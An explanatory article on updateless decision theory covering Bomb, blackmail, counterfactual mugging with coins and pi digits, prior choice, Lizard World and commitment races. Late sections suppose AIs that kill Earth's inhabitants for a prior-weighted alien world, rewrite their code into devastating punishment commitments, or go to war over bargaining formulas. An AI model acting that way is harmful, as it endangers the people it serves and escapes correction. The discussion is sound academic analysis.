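An updateless agent pays Omega after losing the toss and leaves $1,000 in a transparent box. Its defenders point out, correctly in one precise sense, that agents with its policies end up richer on average. Critics ask whether this makes these choices rational once the agent has seen the result of the toss or the contents of the box.

### The ex ante argument

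Consider an agent that updates on each observation and then chooses by whatever rule it likes. A list of what it would do after every possible observation is itself a policy, which we can call *g*. An updateless agent compares all policies, including *g*, and follows the policy *f*\* that has the highest expected utility under the prior. Therefore

EU(*f*\*) ≥ EU(*g*).

The updateless agent's policy, *f*\*, can't do worse by the prior than the updating agent's policy, *g*, because the updateless agent could always have chosen *g*. In Dai's urn, the two policies are the same. In counterfactual mugging, *g* is to refuse, which is worth $0, and *f*\* is to pay, which is worth $4,950.

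The argument assumes that choosing a policy costs nothing. An agent that spent $5,000 on computing time to find the best policy for the mugging would have done better to refuse. The argument also assumes that outcomes depend only on the agent's policy, not on how the agent arrived at it. If Omega paid a bonus to every agent that updates, an updateless agent would earn less than one that updates, even if both acted identically. The agent must also estimate correctly how outcomes depend on its policy. The probabilities on both sides of the inequality come from the agent's prior, which may be bad.

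The inequality also doesn't specify what kind of dependence counts. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor reads the agent's DNA at birth. An adult who commits to taking one box can't affect that prediction, so if only causal effects count, two-boxing is the best policy from any standpoint after birth. If the policy counts as evidence about the DNA, one-boxing is best, so one-boxers and two-boxers can both say they are following the best policy ex ante.

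This does not yet show that following *f*\* is rational ex post, because another inequality favors the updating agent. After tails, that agent picks the act with the highest expected utility given tails, so no other act, including the one *f*\* prescribes, can have higher expected utility by those probabilities. Each agent does best by its own standard, and neither inequality shows which standard should govern the choice. To conclude that the agent should pay, we need the further premise that the rational act is the one the best policy prescribes. Critics attack this premise with cases where acting on it is disastrous.

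### A live bomb

The best known of these cases is Bomb, which the philosopher Will MacAskill used against FDT. The last person in the universe must take one of two boxes, Left or Right. Right is safe but costs, say, $100. Left is free, but he can see a live bomb in it and will burn to death if he takes it. A predictor who died long ago forecast what he would do on seeing a bomb in Left. She put a bomb there if she expected him to take Right, and nothing if she expected him to take Left. She errs once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) times, and he knows all this.

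Let *V* be the dollar value he places on his life. If his policy is to take Right, the predictor almost certainly plants the bomb and he loses $100. If his policy is to take Left, she almost certainly leaves the box empty and he loses nothing, but he has a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of dying. Left is therefore the better policy unless *V* is more than about 10²⁶ dollars. If he values his life at $10 million, his expected loss from Left is far less than a cent. Under FDT and UDT, he should take Left even though he can see the bomb there.

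Many critics think this refutes both theories, because he can see that Left will kill him and that Right won't. The predictor's accuracy doesn't help him if he takes Left, since he is then the one person in a trillion trillion she got wrong.

Defenders reply that one should consider everyone who has the policy. Among a trillion trillion such people, about one burns to death and the rest save $100 each. People who drive across town to save $100 accept a far greater risk of dying. This is a good argument for adopting the policy, but the driver, unlike the person who burns, doesn't know in advance that he will crash on this trip.

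A second reply is that our horror at taking Left may come from doubts about the story. Suppose he thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the predictor was a fraud who planted bombs at random in half of all cases. With *V* at $10 million, the policy of taking Left now has an expected cost of

1/10,000 × ½ × $10,000,000 = $500,

while taking Right still costs about $100. An updateless agent with this prior takes Right. It does so whenever its probability of fraud is above about 1 in 50,000, and it is hard to imagine evidence that would make a sane person more confident than that in such a predictor. The reply explains why nobody should expect to face Bomb in real life. It doesn't answer a critic who stipulates that the person has no such doubts.

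### Two ways of keeping score

Schwarz makes the same complaint about a more ordinary case. Someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once. The blackmailer is extremely good, but not perfect, at predicting who will pay, and the victim knows nothing like this will ever happen again. Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay. Under FDT, the victim should refuse, because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz answers that the victim is already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail "isn't on the table".

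Suppose ruin costs $1,000,000 and the blackmailer misjudges one person in ten million, threatening nearly everyone who would pay and almost no one who would refuse.

| Policy | Average loss, everyone | Average loss, people who get blackmailed |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | About $1 | $1 |
| Refuse | About $0.10 | $1,000,000 |

If the predictor's error rate is above about one in a million, an updateless agent would pay too. As in Bomb, the theory's shocking advice applies only when the predictor is extremely accurate.

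Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT agents outperform others. Schwarz replies that this depends on which column one reads. He grants that an engineer designing an agent to do well over its lifetime should look at the first column. To test a theory of rational choice, he prefers to ask how its followers do in a wide range of decision problems, however they came to face them. By that measure, CDT does better in the blackmail case and with transparent boxes, whether the large one is full or empty. He admits that he can't prove his test is the right one.

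In the comments, one defender argued that the situations where CDT does better can't arise with perfect predictors, and that with nearly perfect ones they are much rarer than the situations where FDT does better. Schwarz answered that he had imperfect predictors in mind, and accepted that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. Another defender, quoted there, argued that a victim who refuses is probably just a hypothetical person in the blackmailer's reasoning. Schwarz said he was sure he was real and that nothing he did could make him hypothetical. The l-zombie argument is consistent with this, but it will persuade only someone who already thinks the choice should take account of what hypothetical victims do.

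Schwarz also proposes changing what agents want so that they resist blackmail. A man so proud that he would rather be ruined along with the blackmailer than submit refuses to pay even under CDT. Twins who care about each other's prison sentences as much as their own cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Such agents would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks situations like that almost never arise. Evolution may well have dealt with the problem in people this way. Changing an agent's desires isn't an option if its goals are already fixed, and pride doesn't give an agent a reason to pay Omega.

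He also questions how FDT calculates. Suppose it recommends one act in the blackmail case and another in an unrelated problem. When an agent imagines FDT giving different advice about blackmail, it is unclear whether the advice on the unrelated problem stays the same. If it changes too, the agent might refuse to pay because of the benefits of a different choice in the unrelated problem. UDT1.1 partly answers this worry because the agent can change a policy one entry at a time, though it still has to estimate what would follow from the change.

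### Testing theories instead of acts

Schwarz points out that even the engineer's test may not favour FDT, because someone might set out to punish agents that use it. Preston Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018) defends judging theories by their results and explains why such a punisher wouldn't count against a theory. If somebody poisons every patient who receives a flu treatment, that doesn't show the treatment is ineffective. For Greene, a fair test gives agents accurate beliefs and unlimited reasoning power, and doesn't reward or punish them for using a particular theory. Newcomb's problem is fair in this sense, because the predictor rewards anyone it expects to take one box, whatever their reasons.

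Greene compares decision theory to drug research, where a scientist varies one thing and controls for the rest. In his example, James Joyce's version of Newcomb's problem, a psychologist pays $1,000,000 into someone's bank account on Friday if he predicts that she will refuse the $1,000 note he will offer her on Monday. An experimenter who varies her act while holding her bank balance fixed will find that accepting the note always leaves her $1,000 richer. An experimenter who instead varies the theory she follows, and lets the psychologist predict what each kind of person will do, will find that people who refuse the note usually have the million. Both findings about cause and effect are correct, and the dispute is over which experiment measures rationality.

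Greene favours varying the theory. Bad luck, false beliefs and limited ability can all keep people from their goals, but he finds it odd to think of rationality as another obstacle. He draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked people to name heads or tails and offered a prize if a partner in another room named the same one. Choosing at random wins half the time. Most people say heads and do much better, though that answer is hard to derive from axioms of rational choice. Schelling concluded that the best rule anyone can find is a rational rule, whatever its justification.

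A causal decision theorist can accept the results of both experiments and still take the note. Greene advises such a person to admit that rational people end up poorer in this case, and to stop saying that the psychologist rewards irrationality, since he rewards a predicted refusal. Greene's argument therefore makes the ex ante case clearer, but it persuades only those who already find it odd that rationality makes people poor.

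It also isn't enough to defend UDT in every case. Greene's experiment starts when an agent can adopt a decision theory, so that it captures all the effects of adopting one. He says that if a predictor acts before the agent is born, we are no longer testing the agent's decision theory, but perhaps the process that generates agents. His defence therefore covers someone who leaves $1,000 beside a full transparent box, but not someone who takes only Box B because of what Prometheus foresaw. It doesn't cover Schwarz's Procreation case either, because the son's theory had no effect on his father. Schwarz sees no statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in that case.

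A defender of UDT could start the experiment earlier and include everyone who might have been created. The experimenter would then need a way to score people who never exist, and comparing final wealth doesn't provide one.

### Keeping a commitment

Some people accept UDT's recommendations without accepting it as a theory of rational choice. On this view, CDT may be right that taking Right is the rational act once you see the bomb. But everyone agrees that it helps to commit oneself before a prediction, so a sensible person would commit, as early as possible, to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who takes Left is then keeping that commitment. He needn't believe that he is changing the past or acting for the sake of other possible people.

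This makes the behaviour easier to understand, since people do resolve at night to get up early and then get up even though they no longer want to. It is hard to say what the commitment covers. Greene examines three philosophers' attempts to build a theory around earlier plans.

David Gauthier proposed that an agent should carry out a plan if following it maximised expected utility at some earlier time. He didn't specify which time, and this matters in Newcomb's problem, where the best plan before the prediction is to take one box and the best plan afterwards is to take both.

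Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser" keeps to plans that it actually resolved on, so the time that matters is when it made the plan. But an agent that first hears of the game after the prediction is made has no plan to keep to, so it takes both boxes.

Christopher Meacham's agent follows the strategy it would have committed to using its initial probabilities, before it had any evidence, whether or not it actually made that commitment. Greene asks whether such an agent would take one box in Newcomb's problem and also smoke in the lesion problem. If the agent treats strategies as evidence, it doesn't smoke. If it considers only their causal effects, it smokes, but its choice in Newcomb's problem depends on whether the prediction has happened yet, and an agent with no evidence doesn't know the date. Let *t* be its probability that the prediction is still to come. With a nearly perfect predictor,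 committing to one box gains $999,000 if the prediction is still to come and loses $1,000 if it isn't, so the agent should commit only if *t* is above 0.001. Greene doubts anyone could say what *t* should be. He suggests FDT might solve the problem, because it relies on logical links instead of dates.

An ordinary person who commits today has less to worry about, because probably no one has already studied them closely enough to predict what they would do in Bomb. But they might not be able to keep the commitment. If they would lose their nerve at the sight of the bomb, a good predictor will have foreseen that, and the commitment gains them nothing.

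### Suspecting that one is the prediction

Another middle position is to keep CDT but change what the agent believes about its situation. An agent that believes it might be the predictor's simulation has a causal reason to take one box. Cooper and colleagues investigate the limits of this idea.

If a predictor is right only 75% of the time, one-boxing is worth 0.75 × $1,000,000 = $750,000 ex ante, and two-boxing is worth 0.25 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $251,000. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin to choose its method. On heads, it fills the opaque box at random. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes one box. It is then right half the time on heads and always on tails, which is 75% overall.

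An agent looking at the boxes could be the real agent after heads, the real agent after tails, or the simulation. This is the Sleeping Beauty problem again. Those who keep the probability of tails at 1/2 assign a probability of 1/4 to being the simulation, and those who raise it to 2/3 assign 1/3. Taking one box is the better choice once this probability exceeds about 0.1%, and both figures are well above that, so a CDT agent takes one box either way.

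The general result uses the approach that gives 1/3, which Cooper and colleagues call Generalised Thirding. An agent divides its confidence among the positions it might be in according to the average number of its copies in each. A policy passes CDT's test if an agent that expects to follow it has no reason to switch to another act. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had shown that when predictors use only exact copies, the policy that is best ex ante always passes. Cooper and colleagues extend this to predictors that don't run copies, provided that the prediction varies smoothly with the agent's probability of taking each act.

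Bad policies can pass the test too. In one example, Dorothea and her twin Theodora play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Theodora chooses twice, with a drug erasing her memory in between, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gains 2 by defecting, whatever Theodora does, and gains 3 if Theodora cooperates. Each time Theodora chooses, it is as if she ran three simulations of Dorothea, copied the majority with probability 5/6 and otherwise did the opposite. Three policies pass the test in this game.

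| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Expected utility ex ante |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| About 0.36 | 1.68 |
| About 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last of these is her best policy, and the second is her worst. A CDT agent considers changing only one choice at a time. If every simulation is sure to defect, one changed vote never alters the majority, so cooperating only lowers Dorothea's payoff by 2. At 0.36, cooperating and defecting look equally good, because the slope of the expected payoff is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum.

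Something similar happens in Bomb if the predictor makes her forecast by simulating the person seeing a bomb. If he expects to take Left, he should be almost certain that he is the simulation, since real people with that policy almost never see a bomb. He then takes Left to save the real person $100. If he expects to take Right, he is as likely to be real as simulated, and Left carries a 50% chance of burning to death, so he takes Right. Either choice is consistent with expecting to make it, so CDT with these beliefs permits the updateless choice, Left, but doesn't require it.

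The method also fails for predictions that change abruptly. Suppose a predictor fills the opaque box only if the agent's probability of taking one box is at least 90%. The best policy is to take one box exactly 90% of the time, which guarantees the million and gives a 10% chance of the extra $1,000. To randomise this way, a CDT agent must think the two acts equally good, so its probability of being the prediction must have one exact value. If the transparent box held $2,000, the best policy would be the same but that value would be different, and beliefs about where one is shouldn't depend on the size of the prizes. Cooper and colleagues prove that in some problems with abrupt changes, no reasonable theory of such beliefs makes the best policy acceptable to a CDT agent. They also show that the method works only if the agent's counterparts randomise independently of one another.

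The method is demanding even where it works, because a causal decision theorist may have to suspect that it is a prediction even when the predictor simulates nobody. Cooper and colleagues suggest that this could be reasonable if whether an agent identifies with something depends only on how that thing behaves. In counterfactual mugging, the causal decision theorist has to doubt that the coin really landed tails, and it takes the heads world into account because it might be there. An updateless agent takes the heads world into account even though it knows the coin landed tails.

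### Updating and influence are separate choices

Arguments about UDT often conflate the question of whether an agent should update with the question of what it should count as influence. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* separates the two by giving the agent's decision rule its own node in a diagram. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the rule to both the decision and the prediction. A CDT agent imagines setting the decision directly, which removes the arrow from the rule to the decision and leaves the prediction unchanged. An EDT agent treats the decision as evidence about the rule, and therefore about the prediction. An updateless agent evaluates the rule itself, without updating on its observations.

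Each way of handling observations can go with each of three kinds of influence, which gives six theories.

| Theory | Updates? | What counts as influence | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, large one full | Prisoner's Dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Yes | Evidence | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| CDT | Yes | Physical causation | Both | Both | Defect |
| Updating FDT | Yes | Logical dependence | One box | Both | Cooperate |
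| Updateless EDT | No | Evidence | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | No | Physical causation | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | No | Logical dependence | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT takes only one box in Newcomb's problem even when it can see the million, because changing its rule would have physically changed the prediction. But it still defects against its twin in the prisoner's dilemma, because changing the rule in one machine doesn't physically change the rule in the other.

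Dai's UDT is updateless, but its place on the other scale is less clear. Dai meant it to be evidential, but *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* groups it with FDT because both seem to rely on the same kind of dependence, though neither is fully formalized. An agent can estimate what updateless EDT needs by observing how similar agents fare, but nobody yet knows what observation or experiment would show the effects of changing a logical fact. Updateless EDT seems to differ from FDT only in disputed cases such as the smoking lesion, so the paper considers it probably an adequate substitute for FDT.

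The ex ante argument supports the three updateless theories in the bottom half of the table over the updating theories in the top half, but it doesn't favor any one of the three over the others. Each recommends the policy that is best ex ante by its own account of influence, and they still give different recommendations in the twin case.

An agent that updates can also cooperate with its twin. Work from 2025 on embedded universal predictive intelligence studies agents that predict their own actions along with the rest of their environment. Commentators describe these agents as coordinating with similar agents while still updating. If so, they belong with EDT or updating FDT. They could cooperate with a twin but would refuse to pay Omega after seeing the coin land tails.

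## Which knowledge should the agent decide from?

An updateless agent ranks policies by its prior, so telling it not to update isn't enough without also specifying which prior it should keep. The choice of prior matters less for an agent that updates, because, as Sterkenburg and de Heide note, well-known results show that Bayesian learners who see the same data tend to end up agreeing. Data help an updateless agent less because it keeps counting worlds that the data contradict.

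### Two priors, opposite policies

Suppose Omega draws one ball from a bag, and only Omega knows what colours the bag contains. Omega pays the agent $10,000 if the ball is white and Omega predicts that the agent would hand over $100 for a ball of any other colour. The ball is green, and Omega asks for the $100.

One agent started with two possibilities, white and not white, and gave each a probability of 1/2. It values the policy of paying at

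½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950.

Another agent started with a list of 200 colours and gave each a probability of 1/200. It values the same policy at

1/200 × $10,000 − 199/200 × $100 = −$49.50.

The first agent pays and the second refuses. Each assigned equal probability to every possibility it had listed, and the green ball doesn't show which list was better. If the two agents updated, they would both refuse, and the difference between their priors would no longer matter.

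Most discussions of UDT avoid this difficulty by taking the prior from the description of the problem. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) points out how much this assumes. In counterfactual mugging, Omega reports that the coin landed tails, and whoever applies the theory has to construct an earlier standpoint from which heads and tails were equally likely. They also assume that nothing else in the agent's prior affects the choice. But a real agent would have to learn from experience that it was dealing with an honest predictor, which requires starting with a broad prior that contains many other possibilities.

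### A mugging with a digit of pi

Choosing a prior is even harder when the uncertainty is mathematical. Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) replaces the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. Omega has worked out that the digit is 8 and, because 8 is even, asks the agent for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have paid $10,000 to an agent it predicted would pay in the even case.

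Before calculating the 10,000th digit of pi, the agent has no reason to favour odd or even, so it gives them equal odds, and the policy of paying is worth $4,950 as before. After calculating it, the agent knows that a world in which the digit is odd is mathematically impossible, whereas a world in which a coin landed heads instead of tails can be described without contradiction.

Nesov thinks the two cases are essentially the same and leans towards paying in both. The argument for paying is again about consistency. An agent that can bet on digits of pi must assign them probabilities, and before doing the calculation it would commit to paying. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* draws the uncomfortable conclusion that the agent seems to need a fixed prior over mathematical statements and must keep paying even when the answer looks as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

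The case against paying starts from a policy that seems to do well whether the digit is even or odd. When Omega asks for money, the agent calculates the digit and pays only if it is odd. If the digit is even, the agent keeps its $100. If it is odd, Omega runs the agent's program to see whether it would pay. The program calculates that the digit is odd and pays, so Omega gives the agent $10,000. This policy has an expected value of $5,000, which is $50 more than always paying.

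To predict what the agent would do if the digit were even, Nesov's Omega instead alters the program, replacing the step that tests the digit with the answer "even". The altered program refuses, and the agent gets nothing.

| Policy | Value if Omega runs the program unaltered | Value if Omega overwrites the result |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Always refuse | $0 | $0 |
| Calculate, and pay only if the digit is odd | $5,000 | $0 |

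A defender of paying can add that an Omega that runs the program unaltered answers the wrong question, since it rewards an agent that would never have paid when asked. But overwriting the result makes sense only if there is a definite way to do it. One commenter on Nesov's post asked whether the agent should still pay if Omega used the number 0 instead of the digit, and how anyone would work out what the agent would do if 0 were odd. Nesov replied that all the agent's knowledge of the 10,000th digit comes from one procedure, so one can change the result there and trace what follows. He thought the same idea applied to 0, though changing basic facts about odd and even numbers would be much harder because they affect far more of the agent's reasoning.

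The commenter concluded that there is no objective answer to what an agent would do if the digit were even, because Omega's forecast depends on the details of Omega's code. An agent that knew those details would rewrite itself to suit them, so there could be no single decision algorithm that every agent would want to keep. Another reader, discussing *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, found the same problem in a version where the agent checks the digit for itself. If the digit is odd, the check shows that it is odd, so there is no fact about what the agent would have done after confirming that it was even. Omega could ask what the agent would do if the check malfunctioned, but then the agent has to doubt its own mental processes.

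Dai suggested that the agent should have this kind of doubt. If Omega makes its prediction by altering a copy of the program, an agent whose calculation returns "even" can't tell whether the digit really is even or the agent itself is the altered copy. It should therefore act as if it didn't know, and pay. On this account, the agent can still believe that mathematics couldn't have been different. But the argument fails if Omega doesn't run the program, as do other arguments that rely on the agent suspecting it is a simulation.

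Whether to pay therefore depends partly on which calculations count as already done when the agent's prior is fixed, and the instruction not to update doesn't settle this. If the prior includes no arithmetic, the agent should pay even when Omega uses 0, assuming Omega can make sense of the question. If the prior includes every calculation that takes less than a second, the agent should refuse when Omega uses 0 but pay when Omega uses a digit that takes longer to work out. If the prior also includes the calculation of that digit, the agent should refuse in both cases.

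People could face the same choice in a negotiation. *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012) considers parties who want one AI to serve them all. They could agree now on how much weight to give each party's utility function, but those weights would probably look wrong once they had worked out the relevant mathematics. They could let the AI set the weights later, when it knows more. Or they could bargain as if they knew even less than they do, which is what the agent does when it pays even though it has already calculated the digit.

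### The cost of knowing too little

The simplest rule, choosing the most ignorant prior available, would keep the most worlds in the calculation but require the agent to plan for everything it might ever observe. The agent couldn't compare all the possible policies, or even write them down. It would make plans that turned out to have no clear meaning, like a board-game player who plans a move they then discover is illegal. It could also lose track of its own goals if it ignored enough of what it knew. For example, an agent that planned as if it had never heard of hospitals couldn't rank policies by how much they helped hospitals.

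Nesov therefore proposes that an agent should choose how much to forget. An agent that sets aside part of its knowledge reasons as a different, more ignorant agent would. Deciding updatelessly then means choosing such an agent and following its policy. For instance, after losing Omega's toss, the agent could follow a version of itself that doesn't know the result. It could have followed the same version if the toss had gone the other way, and sharing this version coordinates its behaviour in the two worlds.

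The agent has to choose the adviser without looking at the advice. Otherwise, an agent that had just lost the toss would pick an adviser that recommended refusing, and would in effect be updating again. Nesov compares this to acausal trade, where an agent must decide whom to trade with. The adviser could be a moral principle, or knowledge that the agent shares with someone else, as long as it can take the form of an agent that makes decisions. Nesov's proposal makes the choice of prior explicit but doesn't provide a rule for choosing among advisers.

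Nesov also criticises the global form of UDT, in which the agent picks a single policy covering every input. He thinks it tries to solve two problems at once. One is how to coordinate instances of an agent that face different situations. UDT has them all make the same calculation, but real instances may have different amounts of computing time or be working on unrelated tasks. He would let them decide in different ways and cooperate as unrelated agents can.

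The other problem is how to keep an agent caring about worlds that its observations contradict. Nesov sees this as a problem of preserving values. In his view, the agent's instances should share a fixed definition of what they value that still applies in worlds unlike their own, including worlds with different physical laws. He admitted that he was utterly confused about how to write one. A reader also questioned his claim that we know unrelated agents can cooperate so widely.

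### When strange worlds dominate the prior

An agent with a broad prior can also end up optimizing for worlds its designers would regard as absurd. Demski's example in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* is Lizard World, whose inhabitants value updating for its own sake. They richly reward any agent whose policy is to choose as an updating agent would, except when responding to the lizards' offer.

Suppose the agent's prior gives Earth and Lizard World a probability of 1/2 each. Paying Omega on Earth contributes 1/2 × $4,950 = $2,475 to the value of a policy, while refusing contributes half of the lizards' reward. The agent therefore refuses on Earth if the reward is more than $4,950. If Lizard World has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the reward has to be more than 999 × $4,950, or about $4.9 million. Knowing that it lives on Earth doesn't help the agent. The agent can influence Lizard World more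 easily than most worlds it doesn't live in, because the lizards respond directly to its policy.

A prior broad enough to learn from may contain many worlds like this, including some whose inhabitants run simulations and reward whatever behaviour they like. One commenter described a version with an AI that wants to maximise the welfare of creatures in the world it comes from. There are a million times as many such AIs on an alien planet as on Earth. One policy gives the aliens a modest paradise, worth 1, and Earth nothing. The other gives Earth a much better paradise, worth 10, and the aliens nothing. Since the AI was far more likely to come from the alien planet, the first policy is worth almost 1 under the prior and the second about 0.00001. An updateless AI would follow the first policy even if it knew it was on Earth, which might kill everyone there.

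Another participant replied that this prior expresses what the AI cares about. Making a world a million times more probable has the same effect on the AI's choices as multiplying everything at stake there by a million. If the prior gives the aliens that much weight, the AI cares about them that much, and by its own standards it has made a good trade. Dai's original theory also treats the weights as part of the agent's preferences.

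This is a good reply if the agent really has those preferences. It is less convincing if a designer chose a broad prior only so that the agent could learn, without meaning it to care about lizards. The same participant suggested that the AI could update only on facts that clarify its goals, such as which planet "Earth" refers to. But if probabilities and utilities can stand in for each other, it is unclear which facts those are. For example, an agent facing a full transparent box might decide that the world it cares about is one where the money is already there, and take both boxes.

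Demski also imagines that we know exactly what humans value but have narrowed the human prior to only two candidates. A very capable AI could find out which candidate is right. If it instead stayed updateless and gave the two even odds, it might cause a catastrophe by the standards of the correct one, so we would want it to learn which one that is. Demski thinks people are in a similar position, because they are still working out which prior they endorse.

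One critic objected that ordinary UDT can already handle this kind of learning. Suppose one envelope holds $100, opening another loses $10,000, and a long calculation would show which is which. An AI can have a prior that the $100 is in whichever envelope the calculation picks out. If it has enough time, it does the calculation and opens the right envelope. But updating does no harm here, as with the urn, so the objection doesn't show what the AI should do when its choice after one result affects how it fares after the other.

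### Paying for the same toss every week

In another of Demski's examples, Omega returns every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000 every week it predicted the agent would have paid after tails. The agent can afford the payments, and each dollar is worth the same to it. Judged by the agent's prior, each payment is as good a deal as the first, so an updateless agent pays forever.

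Many people who would pay once will feel foolish by the hundredth week, when they have paid $10,000 for the sake of a world that never existed. Demski expects them to feel even more uneasy if Omega uses a digit of pi.

He uses the case to introduce a condition he calls Eventual Learning. The agent always decides from what it knew at some earlier time, and that earlier time keeps moving forward without limit. For example, an agent that decides from what it knew 100 weeks ago pays for the first 100 weeks and then stops. If Omega instead tosses a new coin each week, the agent keeps paying, because the latest result is never 100 weeks old. Lizard World also stops affecting the agent's decisions once the agent has known for 100 weeks that it lives on Earth.

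An agent that stops paying gives up $4,950 a week from then on, judged by its original prior, so it would want to rewrite itself to never update. Demski answers that nobody has proved that an updateless agent wouldn't rewrite itself too, and that an agent with a bad enough prior might notice the problem and change itself. He uses Eventual Learning to show that UDT may prevent an agent from learning which problem it faces, although the usual examples assume that it has already learned this. He doesn't claim that every rational agent must satisfy Eventual Learning.

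### Races to commit first

Choosing when to stop updating becomes dangerous when other agents are making the same choice. An example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or drive straight. The row driver's payoff is listed first, then the column driver's.

| | Swerve | Drive straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Drive straight | 1, −1 | −100, −100 |

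If one driver visibly throws out the steering wheel, the other does best to swerve, so each wants to commit first. Suppose a driver must decide whether to commit before finding out what the other has done, and let *c* be the probability that the other has already committed. Assume that two uncommitted drivers both swerve. Committing is worth (1 − *c*) − 100*c* and waiting is worth −*c*, so committing is better if *c* is below 1%. If both drivers put *c* at 0.5%, each has a good reason to commit, and they crash.

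Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* argues that this can happen to any agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their acts. Such agents threaten others when they expect to gain from it, and they give in to credible threats. The order that matters in the race depends on what each agent has learned about the other, and may differ from the order in which they act. An agent that learns of a rival's commitment before making its own has lost the race, even if the rival lives far away or in the distant future. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once. Real agents can't think everything through beforehand, so they have to decide how much to think before they commit.

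In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs decide early on to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above what a certain formula allows as bullying, and the other uses a slightly different formula. They meet many years later and end up at war. Kokotajlo says that such agents have a reason to think longer before committing, but competition pushes them to commit while they are less wise than they could have been. He adds that an AI could make devastating commitments far more easily than a person can, by changing its code. When he first heard of updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he couldn't actually commit himself to anything.

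Martín Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, describes the underlying trade-off. An agent that lets its actions depend on new information can respond better to what it finds, but others can exploit that dependence. For example, a driver who swerves for anyone committed to going straight avoids crashes but gives others a reason to commit. Never swerving deters anyone who predicts it, but causes a crash with anyone who has also committed. No rule can settle which policy is better for every prior, and the agent must choose before it learns what the others are like. Updateless agents with different priors may therefore choose policies that clash.

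Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because learning means responding to news as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said that the trade-off remains because the earlier self still has to decide which responses to allow. He also doubted that much greater intelligence would make coordination easy. As a Go player improves, it gets easier to beat a human but not a copy of oneself. Soto thinks bargaining may be more like playing against the copy, since smarter agents also find cleverer ways to take a larger share.

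### Updating on some things only

One commenter on Soto's post proposed that agents should update on their own calculations but not on their observations. Such an agent would pay Omega after a coin toss but refuse once it had calculated the digit of pi. It would never have a reason to avoid thinking, so commitment races would be less dangerous. The commenter accepted that the agent would lose money in a world full of muggings based on mathematics, but doubted that such worlds were common. The proposal also wouldn't help the agent in Newcomb's problem that simulated its predictor and lost the million by acting on what it had calculated.

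Soto objected that philosophers have long doubted there is a sharp line between learning by calculation and learning by observation. Soto added that even if everyone drew the line in the same place, some agents might still commit before calculating, to exploit those that wait. The commenter thought one could define an agent well enough by its prior and the channel through which it receives observations, and was willing to lose some value to agents that committed early.

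*Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) proposes that an agent revise its prior when it becomes aware of a new possibility, then ask which policy would have been best under the revised prior. This matters because real agents may fail to think of a possibility at all, which is different from thinking it unlikely. In a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one of the idea's originators explained that the agent can also revise its prior after reflecting on how priors should be chosen.

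Suppose an agent has decided to pay Omega and then realises for the first time that tricksters might imitate Omega, take $100 from anyone who will pay, and never give out a prize. If its revised prior says that 99% of such visitors are tricksters, and it can't tell them from Omega, paying is worth

0.01 × $4,950 − 0.99 × $100 = −$49.50,

and it should refuse. If only half are tricksters, paying is worth $2,425 and the agent still pays, even though it knows that the coin landed tails. The result of the toss isn't a new possibility, so the agent doesn't revise its prior because of it.

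Adding hypotheses late has a drawback even for agents that do update. Sterkenburg and de Heide show that one proposal for doing this loses the usual guarantee that a learner's beliefs will approach the truth, though they offer a version that keeps a form of it. Soto thinks open-minded updatelessness helps agents look for partial commitments that are less likely to end badly, but doesn't remove the trade-off he describes. One defender replied under his post that if an agent knows a specific reason why revising its prior would be harmful, such as that others would punish it for doing so, the theory itself can recommend that the agent stop.

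Soto has suggested that "slow-learning policy selection" describes real agents better. A small part of the agent, with little computing time, recommends policies that the rest of it follows. That part also learns, but much more slowly than the rest. The agent may therefore pay Omega for a long time and eventually stop, much as it would under Eventual Learning.

Scott Garrabrant and Diffractor suggested a different compromise, in which the hypotheses in a prior bargain over the agent's policy. Demski thinks this might justify mostly ignoring Lizard World, because it demands too much of every other world. Bargaining might also limit how often an agent pays for the same toss. He admitted that the idea was still vague, and that in a single mugging the losing side has nothing to gain from a bargain. He asked whether it was connected to the choice between ordinary averages and geometric ones, which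 multiply outcomes instead of adding them. The LessWrong page *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which he revised in May 2026, lists his later post *Geometric UDT* (November 2025) among the work on combining updating with updatelessness.

The type of average an agent uses could change how much it pays. Suppose an agent has $10,000 whichever way the coin lands, and Omega asks for $100 up to 100 times because of one toss. If the agent's policy is to pay *n* times, it ends with $10,000 − $100*n* after tails and $10,000 + $10,000*n* after heads. The ordinary average rises with every payment, so an agent that maximizes it pays until it has nothing left. The geometric mean is highest at 49 or 50 payments, so an agent that maximizes that pays about half its money and then refuses. An ordinary updateless agent whose utility is the logarithm of its wealth would stop at the same point, so the geometric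 rule adds something new only if the agent applies it to utilities instead of dollars.
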